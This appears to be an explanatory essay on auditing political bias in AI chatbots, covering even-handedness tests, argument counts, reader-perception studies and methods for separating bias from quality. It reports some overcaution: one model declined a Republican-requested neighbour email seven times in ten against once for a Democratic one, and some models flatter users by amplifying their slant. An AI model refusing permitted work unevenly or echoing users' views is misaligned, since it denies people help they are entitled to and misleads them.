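| Model | Even-handed pairs | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% | No system prompt, least thinking |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% | System prompt, thinking on |
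| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | System prompt, thinking off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | System prompt, thinking off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% | No system prompt, low reasoning |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | System prompt |

("Thinking" and "reasoning" refer to text that a model writes for itself before it answers.)

Anthropic describes the top four models as similarly even-handed. The 1,350 pairs come in groups of nine on the same topic, so their results may not be independent. If they were, chance would usually move a score near 95 percent by no more than 1.2 points, and the three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet would be hard to dismiss. If all nine pairs in a group always passed or failed together, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Anthropic adds that repeating the whole test could move the scores by more than its own error margins. The order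 of the top four therefore means little, but Llama 4, with about 460 uneven pairs, scored far too low for chance to explain the difference.

GPT-5's place is harder to judge because the test conditions differed. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt recently updated to ask for even-handed behaviour. It included other companies' system prompts only where they were public, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5's 89 percent is therefore a score for the model without a system prompt, not for ChatGPT as most people use it. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so a prompt might explain some of the five or six points between GPT-5 and Claude. Prompts can't explain the whole ranking, since Gemini came first without one and Llama 4 came last with one.

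Claude, the grader, was also one of the models tested. The effect on the results seems limited, since GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92 percent of a sample of answer pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude graded more strictly than GPT-5 when both answers were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive.

High percentages also depend on what the grader looks for. No leading model reached 50 percent on Phan and colleagues' measure of even rhetoric. That measure often compares different topics, while Anthropic compares opposite positions on a single topic. A chatbot might write equally useful essays for and against a border wall and still use harsher language about one religion than another.

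### Where the counterarguments fall

The opposing-perspectives score comes closest to counting caveats in Anthropic's test. The grader rates each answer from 1 (a confident argument with no hedging) to 5 (so hedged that its position is hard to make out). Ratings of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging the other side. Anthropic scores each answer separately, then averages the scores of the two answers in each pair.

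That average can't show which side gets the caveats. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46 percent. A model would average 46 percent if it hedged that share of its answers on each side, but also if it hedged 92 percent of its answers against immigration and none of its answers in favour:

$$\frac{46 + 46}{2} = \frac{92 + 0}{2} = 46$$

The asymmetry is zero in one case and 92 points in the other. (Anthropic also applies a cut-off to each pair, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't restore the direction.)

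The extreme case is unlikely in a model that scores well on even-handedness, because a grader would probably find a heavily hedged essay less persuasive than a confident one. A smaller gap, such as 50 percent against 42, could easily go unnoticed, as could a light caveat that appears on only one side. A sentence such as "economists dispute these figures" would probably get an essay a rating of 2, which doesn't count. A chatbot could add that sentence to every essay in support of *A Smaller Intake* and to none in support of *Room for Millions* without changing its score.

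Anthropic could largely solve this by publishing separate rates for left-leaning and right-leaning requests. In its 2025 results, it first gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's pooled rate as 28 percent and later corrected it to 35, which moved the model from behind Llama 4 to just ahead of Grok 4. Readers can't tell from either figure which side's essays contained the counterarguments.

A higher rate of acknowledging opposing perspectives isn't obviously better, either. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to do this, and listed the change as an improvement. That makes sense for a user who wants to understand an issue, but less sense for one who has asked for advocacy. A student who has to argue one side in a debate, for example, may have no use for an essay that keeps conceding points to the other.

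### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. Most of its questions call for an explanation, while many of Anthropic's tasks have the model argue a case. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. For each topic, one question is neutral, one leans mildly liberal, one leans mildly conservative, and two are emotionally charged, one from each side. In the set about the border, the charged liberal question asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

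A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for the five faults described earlier, which include asymmetric coverage. OpenAI tested two older models, GPT-4o and o3, and two versions of GPT-5, and has since replaced all four. The worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. Applied to those scores, that would be a drop of only 0.03 to 0.04 points on the full scale, because the starting scores were already low.

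When the models showed bias, they usually expressed a political opinion as their own, covered one side too selectively, or amplified the user's emotional language. They seldom dismissed the user's view, and refusals were rare, as they were for the challenged books.

Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers most in every model family OpenAI tested. The models were more likely to amplify a user's slant than to dismiss it, so they probably went along with angry liberals more than with angry conservatives. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference, and its score, like Anthropic's, doesn't show which side an answer favors. The charged liberal and conservative questions may also differ in strength. "Racist" accuses opponents, while "invaded" describes a situation, and a model might react to an accusation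 whichever side made it.

The milder questions aren't exact counterparts either. The liberal one on the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, and the conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. A full answer to either will contain mostly conservative arguments, because of what the question asks. If the grader doesn't allow for this, some of the measured bias will come from the wording of the questions.

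OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers in the sample were about cooking, homework or computer code, so the rate of bias among political answers is more informative. If one answer in 25 concerned politics, that rate would be less than 0.25 percent, or one in 400. That would still be rare, at least by the grader's standard. The test excludes answers that draw on a web search, which may be a large omission for people who ask about recent books.

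### The same answer or equal help

OpenAI tests whether an angry liberal and an angry conservative who ask about the border get the same facts and range of views. Anthropic mostly tests whether opposite requests, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it, get equally good answers. The two essays should contain different arguments.

A chatbot can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users might give angry liberals a stirring case for open borders and angry conservatives an equally stirring case for closed ones. It might do very well on Anthropic's test, since it helps both sides equally. It would do badly on OpenAI's test because each answer amplifies what the user already thinks.

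A chatbot that gave everyone the same pro-immigration lecture, whatever they asked, would look perfect if judged only on whether its answers change with the user's slant. In OpenAI's evaluation, only the separate check for asymmetric coverage could detect the bias. Anthropic's test would detect it immediately, because a user who asked for an essay against immigration would get one in favour.

The two tests also suit different requests about books. OpenAI's approach fits a question such as "what does *A Smaller Intake* get right and wrong?", because a chatbot should give much the same answer whether the user seems to love the book or hate it. Anthropic's approach fits a request for a favourable review of the same book, because the auditor would also ask for a favourable review of *Room for Millions* and compare the two. Neither company's published categories include book reviews or recommendations,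 so the scores are at best indirect evidence of how chatbots handle them.

### When the chatbot has to choose

A chatbot can help both sides equally and still favor one when asked to choose. For example, it might write equally strong reviews of the two invented books but pick *Room for Millions* nine times out of ten. In the earlier notation, *A* would be zero for help and 80 percentage points for endorsement.

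In each of Anthropic's pairs, the user supplies the position, which is a serious objection to treating a high even-handedness score as evidence of general fairness. The tasks that ask whether the model "would support" a policy come closest to asking for a choice, but the grader compares the quality of the two answers and doesn't record which policy the model prefers. A thoughtful yes to more immigration and an equally thoughtful no to less immigration could count as even-handed, even though both answers take the same side. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

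Some evidence suggests that how willingly a chatbot helps each side can differ from which side it favours when asked to choose. Eight of Zilinsky's twelve models, for example, leaned towards one party when the voter fitted neither. In a more direct example from The Stochastic Parrot's small test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts when the request was Republican and in one of ten when it was Democratic. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifty. But when the site asked a yes-or-no question about each party and the working class, the model answered no for the Democrats all ten times and yes for the Republicans six times, favouring the party it had been less willing to help. Two items are far too few to characterise a model, but they show why an auditor can't infer one kind of asymmetry from another.

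The two Claude models in that test, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, declined to answer in 7 and 6 of 24 yes-or-no responses, respectively. When they refused to give a one-word answer, they did so for both sides of the question. This treats both sides evenly, but a user who wanted a decision does not get one.

One reply to the objection is that people rarely ask a chatbot to choose. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude, or roughly one in fifty of those about elections, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding when the vote was on a judicial race or ballot measure, which get less attention.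 Voters tend to know least about these contests, so a chatbot's preference could have more influence there than in a Senate race.

The figures also cover only votes. Someone who asks for one good book on immigration is also asking the chatbot to choose, and such requests may be far more common than requests for voting advice. An auditor could test this by asking a chatbot many times to pick between two opposing books, reversing the order of the titles in half the requests, and counting the choices for each side and the refusals. The auditor could not predict those counts from a 99 percent score for equal help.

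## How much of each side appears in an answer to a neutral question

Someone who asks "should the country admit more immigrants?" has taken no side, so the chatbot has to decide how much of each side's case to include. An auditor can't use a matched pair to check the answer for balance, because a neutral question has no opposite. The auditor has to judge the single answer by how much space it gives each side and how strongly it presents each side's case.

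Suppose a chatbot's answer gives three arguments for more immigration and one against, but puts the argument against last and calls it the strongest. Counting the arguments would suggest that the answer favours more immigration, but many readers would say it favours less. A program that compared the answer's wording with one-sided essays might place it near the middle. Researchers have tried all three methods on real chatbots.

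### Counting arguments

In mid-2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. It did not use a language model to grade the answers. Its 180 labels work out to 30 questions per model, on subjects ranging from the death penalty to whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, at a ninth-grade reading level and without the first person.

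OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of 30 answers (80 percent), according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. It gave both sides in five answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 percent and gave both sides in the rest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the rest.

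Marketing was a poor guide to the chatbots' answers. Elon Musk has promoted xAI's Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Grok 4.3 did give more right-leaning answers than any other model, but 40 percent of its answers gave only the left's case. Half of the answers from Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave only the left's case. The Decoder says Arya argued for the left "twelve times more often" than for the right. That ratio is impossible with 15 left-only answers out of 30, so the phrase probably means twelve more answers. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning case, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but a single answer is weak evidence for that.

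Thirty questions are also too few to rank the chatbots precisely. If they were a random sample of political disputes, Claude's 43 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the order of Claude, Grok and Arya is unreliable. Gemini's lead and GPT-5.5's high score are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

### Whether 30 words leave room for two sides

An answer can be balanced in 30 words. This one uses 25: "Supporters say more immigrants would fill jobs, pay taxes and start businesses. Opponents say they would strain housing and schools and lower some workers' wages." Gemini gave both sides in 28 of its 30 answers under the same 30-word limit.

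The limit could still make one-sided answers more common. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested this by repeating the Post's experiment on two of the models and removing its restrictions step by step. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
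| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For Claude, the word limit explains most of the effect. For GPT-5.5, it explains about 18 points, and the other instructions explain 28 more, although none of them mentions politics. When the replication's author tested the instructions separately, "Do not give the essay a title" unexpectedly seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests writing that argues for one side. The differences were within the margin of error, so this is only a guess, but it illustrates how an auditor could change a result without meaning to.

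The last row depends on which questions the author judged fair. The author kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The percentages suggest that the author kept 19 of the 30 questions and asked each one five times. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only the left's case in about 65 percent of its answers to the 11 discarded questions, and Claude did so in about 25 percent.

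Discarding these questions seems mostly right. Few conservatives want to conquer territory for resources or ban labour unions, so an answer that argues only against those ideas isn't unfair to conservatives. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, saying it could strengthen the American economy. The Post's method counts that as balance, but it looks more like the false even-handedness that Fisher and colleagues warn about. But this doesn't excuse every one-sided answer to the remaining questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls cited by The Decoder.

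A count can also miss a lean, because an answer that mentions both sides may still clearly favor one. The replication used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to rescore the answers to the surviving questions. By their scores, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers favored the left at least somewhat, although only 21.1 percent failed to give the right's arguments substantial attention. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 29.5 percent and zero. The graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, but the replication's author checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the scores.

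The Post's figure of 80 percent greatly exaggerates how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the right's views in ordinary use, but GPT-5.5 does seem to lean left. Part of the measured lean may come from loaded questions. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", which makes the conservative position sound like opposition to academic freedom. Part may also come from judging products sold worldwide on an American political scale. Support for public health insurance counts as left-leaning in the United States, but conservatives in many other English-speaking countries support it too.

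The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's test, which found little bias on neutral questions. But OpenAI tested earlier models, and an answer that calmly makes the left's case could get a low bias score in OpenAI's test and still count as left-only for the Post.

### Asking readers

For *Measuring perceived slant* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They removed the models' names and showed whole answers in head-to-head comparisons to 10,007 Americans, who judged whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. The participants made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each, which the researchers averaged for each model.

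Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Harrison also writes that Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven. This is hard to reconcile with the neutral averages for Google and DeepSeek unless some readers saw a slant to the right.

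Answers about the death penalty show what readers responded to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and readers rated it as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning and one from Gemini as neutral.

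Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) describes a later run, from late summer 2025, in which Grok came out as the most left-leaning of the major models. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a leftward slant in three of the five. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave the highest marks for quality to answers that readers had rated as unslanted, though people rated answers slanted their own way above answers slanted the other way.

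These rankings differ from the Post's, though Google's models did best in both. Readers saw DeepSeek's models as nearly neutral and xAI's as strongly left-leaning, while in the Post's count DeepSeek had far more left-only answers than xAI's Grok. The companies had released new models between the two studies, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

### What a request for neutrality changed

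The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, trusted them more and rated them higher. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

This is encouraging because the fix takes only one sentence, but it isn't clear what that sentence fixed. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments from both sides, so at least some of the change was in the content. But a chatbot could probably seem somewhat less slanted by adding "this is a complex issue" to an answer that still argues only one side. An experimenter could test this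 by adding such phrases to the original answers, without changing the arguments, and asking new readers to rate them.

Perceived slant is good evidence of how answers come across. Readers didn't know which company had produced an answer, so they couldn't have been reacting to its reputation. Republican suspicion can't fully explain the perceived leftward slant either, because many Democrats also saw it. Perceived slant may be the most important measure for a company that wants both parties to trust its product.

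Readers' judgments of slant are weak evidence about whether an answer is fair. Readers won't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it, so an answer that left out the best case for a minority view might seem neutral to them. What they consider the middle also depends on where and when they live. As with the Ideological Turing Test, readers who believe a false figure may see the correct one as slanted.

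Hall accepts much of this, saying in the interview with Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", that it may favour the status quo, and that even a just-the-facts tone might strike readers as biased. The three researchers do not think facts explain their results, because most of their questions involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. That defence is reasonable for a question like the death penalty, but it wouldn't work for a study of vaccines or climate science, where the method would first need a separate check on accuracy.

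OpenAI's response to the study was mostly about openness. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour there, said that a company with such a powerful tool has "to be willing to share how you're steering the model", according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers replied that they were measuring how users see the models' default answers, whatever the companies intend. The two statements don't really conflict, because a company can publish its instructions in full and still produce answers that most readers find slanted.

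### Accurate summaries that shift opinion

Readers may also be influenced by a slant they don't notice. A summary of a historical event usually doesn't explicitly argue for either side, but its author still chooses which facts to stress and how to describe them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether those choices affect readers' opinions when all the facts are correct.

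Researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four versions of historical summaries: Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's default, or GPT-4o's with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. Everyone read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

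| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual opinions vary. A value of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia's about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries had the same effect. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning somewhat liberal, which exaggerates a difference of a tenth of a point. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell calls the effects "modest"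 but thinks they could compound for frequent users. The experiment measured opinions right after a single session, so it can't show whether the effects would compound or fade.

The default effect was statistically significant for all participants together, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. This may be only because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. The liberal framing, however, moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

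Aldahoul and colleagues found no persuasive effect when voters discussed policy with an unsteered model. Their result may differ from that of the GPT-4o summary experiment because people are more alert to persuasion when the subject is openly political, or because the summary experiment used Wikipedia as its comparison. Wikipedia isn't neutral, so that experiment shows only that GPT-4o's summaries moved readers to the left of Wikipedia's readers. It doesn't show that they moved readers to the left of where a balanced summary would have put them.

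Both events were protests for causes associated with the left, so a model that wrote sympathetically about any protesters would have produced the same result. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since GPT-4o's default summaries also tended to have a liberal framing when the event was an anti-union protest or an anti-Black race riot. But they didn't test how those summaries affected readers, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

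The finding matters for books because summarising a book involves the same choices of emphasis. A chatbot could describe *A Smaller Intake* without a false statement or hostile adjective and still leave readers less sympathetic to the book's argument than the publisher's description would. An auditor who only counted arguments or caveats would probably miss this effect.

### Placing an answer between a model's own extremes

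In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured balance using each model's own one-sided writing as the scale, rather than a list of arguments or a panel of readers. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, for a total of 2,464 combinations. For each, they asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that took no side. A typical request was to write a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and supporting environmental policies.

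An embedding model, which is a program that turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, converted all the passages. For each combination, a simple statistical classifier then learned to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against. Finally, the researchers applied it to the neutral passages. If *p* is the probability it gives that a neutral passage belongs with those in favour, the passage's score is

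$$s = 2p - 1$$

A passage with a probability of 0.5 scores 0, halfway between the extremes, and one with 0.7 scores 0.4, closer to the case in favour. The researchers standardised these scores, then averaged them across the ten passages and three embedding models to get what they call the neutral point.

This method doesn't require anyone to decide where the political centre is, but it can't show that an answer is balanced, because the model's own extremes set the scale. If a chatbot writes a forceful case for immigration and a weak case against it, a passage halfway between them leans toward immigration. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore say they are measuring consistency, meaning whether a model's neutral writing stays at the same point on the scale when the language changes.

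It doesn't stay in the same place. The table shows what the variation in scores was associated with.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among the ten neutral passages in a combination | 88.0% | |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

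The paper's main finding is that language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model does, but systematic variation is only 12 percent of the total. Nearly all of the language effect depends on the topic, so no language leans the same way on everything. On immigration, for example, the neutral passages closest to the case against were in English, out of 16 languages, and those closest to the case in favour were in French. On healthcare, English was again closest to the case against, while German was among the closest to the case in favour. These positions are relative to the average across languages, so they don't mean that the English passages opposed immigration.

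The 88 percent is at least as important for anyone planning an audit. The ten passages came from ten differently worded requests, and Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the spread to the wording. The spread barely changed when they minimised randomness in the models' choice of words, so that randomness isn't the cause. But differences between requests that all the models shared explain at most 45 percent of the spread. The scores for individual passages also agreed only weakly with human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two human raters, so some of the spread is probably measurement error. Either way, a single answer to a neutral question is very weak evidence about a model, which is another reason to distrust screenshots.

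Part of the language effect may come from the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases the researchers used to build the requests, and every model received the same translations, so an awkward phrase in Thai would have shifted all 11 models together. The models did shift together, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. Swapping one word for a synonym, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, more than half the 0.284 units for a change of language. A change of model moved it by 0.085 units. A second, independent set of translations would show how much of the effect comes from the languages themselves.

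It is also unclear whether the models were reflecting the opinions of people who speak each language. The researchers compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, and found no significant correlation on any of the 11 topics they could test. But with only 16 languages, they could have missed a weak or moderate correlation.

### Gender, immigration and climate change

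Amayuelas and colleagues also reused the one-sided passages as 12,318 matched pairs and had Gemini 3 Flash grade them with a method adapted from Anthropic's. It graded 14.5 percent of the pairs as uneven. Uneven pairs that gave more help to the side in favour outnumbered those that gave more help to the side against by 11.5 to 1. Passages against a position also contained more hedging in every language. Between 60 and 75 percent of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even, compared with more than 82 percent on each of the other eleven topics.

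The 14.5 percent figure depends heavily on the grader. On a subset of pairs that several models graded, Gemini rated 14.1 percent as uneven and GPT-5.4-mini only 2.8 percent. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements and agreed with Gemini in 11, often because the chatbot had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted them. No panel of human readers checked the grades, so the overall rate is less reliable than the finding that uneven treatment was concentrated in three topics, which held for every grader.

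On the three topics, being in favour means supporting gender policies, immigration and environmental policies, so the models gave more help to what Americans would call the left. But on two of the topics, the paired requests aren't real opposites. Some of the sentence templates ask for text for or against the topic itself, which is worded as "gender equality" or "climate change". A model might therefore have to write a report opposing gender equality, which few critics of gender policies would describe as their aim, or one supporting climate change, which has no clear meaning. Some of the unevenness on these topics probably comes from the wording of the requests. Immigration has less of this problem because plenty of people would say that they support it or oppose it, and the models were uneven there too.

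All 11 models helped the side in favour more often, but the share of uneven pairs ranged from 30.8 percent for Cohere's Aya Expanse to 1.2 percent for Mistral Large and 0.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers conclude that switching to another model doesn't remove the gap, though their figures suggest that it nearly can. Gemini graded its own passages, but in a comparison with two other graders, it graded them slightly more strictly.

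## Telling bias from a difference in quality

Suppose a chatbot warns readers about 16 percent of the books that argue for more immigration and 25 percent of the books that argue for less. The chatbot may be harder on restrictionist arguments, or the restrictionist books may contain more errors, in which case a chatbot that ignored politics would also warn about them more often. Both may be true, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributes.

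Counting how often a model prefers news articles from each political perspective can't show by itself whether the model is biased. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) reports such counts and lists three possible explanations for the preferences: text from one perspective may merely appear less biased, one party's media may publish more biased content, or the models may be biased.

### Two hundred books

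Take 100 books on each side, and call a book poor if it contains serious factual errors. Suppose the chatbot warns about 10 percent of good books and 40 percent of poor ones, whichever side they take. If 80 of the books for more immigration are good, but only 50 of the books for less, the numbers of warnings are

$$\text{more: } 80(0.10)+20(0.40)=16 \qquad \text{less: } 50(0.10)+50(0.40)=25$$

The gap is 9 percentage points, even though the chatbot applies the same rule to every book.

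Now suppose the chatbot also adds 10 points to both rates for restrictionist books, so that it warns about 20 percent of the good ones and 50 percent of the poor ones. Warnings on that side rise to 35 and the gap grows to 19 points. If *s* is the share of a side's books at quality level *q*, and *w* is the warning rate for those books, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_q (s_q^{\text{less}}-s_q^{\text{more}})\,w_q^{\text{more}}}_{\text{quality: 9 points}}+\underbrace{\sum_q s_q^{\text{less}}\,(w_q^{\text{less}}-w_q^{\text{more}})}_{\text{unequal treatment: 10 points}}=19$$

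The 9 points are the justified part of the asymmetry, and the 10 points are bias.

The split between unequal treatment and quality can depend on which side's mix of good and poor books the auditor uses. Suppose instead that the chatbot adds 20 points for poor restrictionist books and nothing for good ones. The gap is still 19 points, and the formula still attributes 10 of them to unequal treatment, because half of the restrictionist books are poor. An auditor who used the other side's mix, in which only a fifth of the books are poor, would attribute 4 points to unequal treatment and 15 to quality. The formula above seems better for estimating how restrictionist books would fare under the rule for everyone else.

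A chatbot can still be unfair even if a difference in quality could fully explain the gap in warnings. Imagine a chatbot that can't tell good books from poor ones and warns about every book at its side's average rate, 16 or 25 percent. It produces exactly as many warnings as the fair chatbot, but a good restrictionist book now has a 25 percent chance of a warning instead of 10 percent, because other books on its side are bad. The real difference in quality between the sides doesn't justify treating that book worse. Chatbots may often be unable to judge the quality of obscure books, so an auditor has to compare books of similar quality and can't rely on the totals.

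### Suspended Twitter accounts

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). But the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election.

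Eight professional fact-checkers had rated the news sites, and their politics could have biased the ratings. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from groups of Republicans only. The Trump group still shared far more links to sites that the raters distrusted. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries, showed similar patterns.

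The university's announcement slightly overstates the case when it says the unequal suspensions are "not evidence of biased policies". They are weak evidence, because both unequal rules and unequal behaviour would produce them. The study shows that a neutral rule could have led to a large gap, but it doesn't show that Twitter applied one, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out bias. Automation is another possible explanation besides links, since the pro-Trump accounts were also more likely to be automated. David Rand, one of the researchers, adds that the sample doesn't represent conservatives in general.

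### How a quality measure can mislead

Quality is harder to rate for books than for accounts, and slanted ratings can hide bias completely. Suppose there are 100 books for more immigration and 100 for restricting it, and 70 in each group are good. Reviewers rate every book for more immigration correctly, but they rate 20 of the 70 good restrictionist books as poor. The chatbot follows these ratings and warns about 10 percent of the books rated good and 40 percent of those rated poor.

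Suppose a chatbot warns about 10 percent of well-rated books and 40 percent of badly rated ones, whichever side they take on immigration. Reviewers rate 70 of 100 books for more immigration well, but only 50 of 100 equally good books for less. The chatbot then warns about 19 books for more immigration (7 + 12) and 25 for less (5 + 20). Quality justifies none of this 6-point gap, because the books are equally good. Yet an auditor who adjusts for the ratings will find no bias, because the chatbot treats books with the same rating alike. This mistake is especially likely if the chatbot learned from the same reviews that the auditor uses.

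Ratings with no political slant can cause the opposite mistake. In the earlier example of the fair chatbot, one side had 80 good books and the other had 50. If reviewers misjudge a random fifth of all books, the chatbot still responds to the books' true quality, but the auditor sees only the ratings.

| Auditor's rating | Warnings, books for more immigration | Warnings, books for less immigration |
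|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 of 68 (12%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Poor | 8 of 32 (25%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The chatbot now seems harsher on restrictionist books at both levels of rated quality, even though it treats all books alike. This happens because more of the restrictionist books rated "good" are actually poor. Adjusting for a noisy measure of quality removes only part of the difference in quality, and the rest looks like bias.

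### Reviews, citations, fact-checks and experts

Every available measure of a book's quality has some of these faults. Online reviews are plentiful, but many people read political books because they already agree with them, and others leave bad reviews to punish the author. Citations measure attention more than accuracy, since scholars also cite notorious books to refute them. Fact-checks measure errors most directly, but few books get one, and the checker chooses which claims to examine.

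Experts can rate quality too, provided that their own lean doesn't affect the ratings. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) compared ratings of news articles by ordinary people, journalists and scientists. Both expert groups gave articles from right-leaning outlets low ratings on average, and the scientists gave the lowest. Journalists rated centrist outlets highly, which the researchers think may reflect professional training. Ordinary people's ratings agreed most closely with the experts' on articles from left-leaning outlets. The experts may be right, but an auditor who uses their ratings should test whether the result holds with a different set of judges.

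Many researchers use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores thousands of news outlets. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, show that its "credibility" score gives outlets extra points for being centrist. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, up to two for traffic, and either three if the site considers it "least biased" or one if it is on the left or right. If two outlets both have a "high" factual rating (three points) and medium traffic (one point), a "least biased" one scores 7 and counts as highly credible, while one on the left or right scores 5 and counts as medium.

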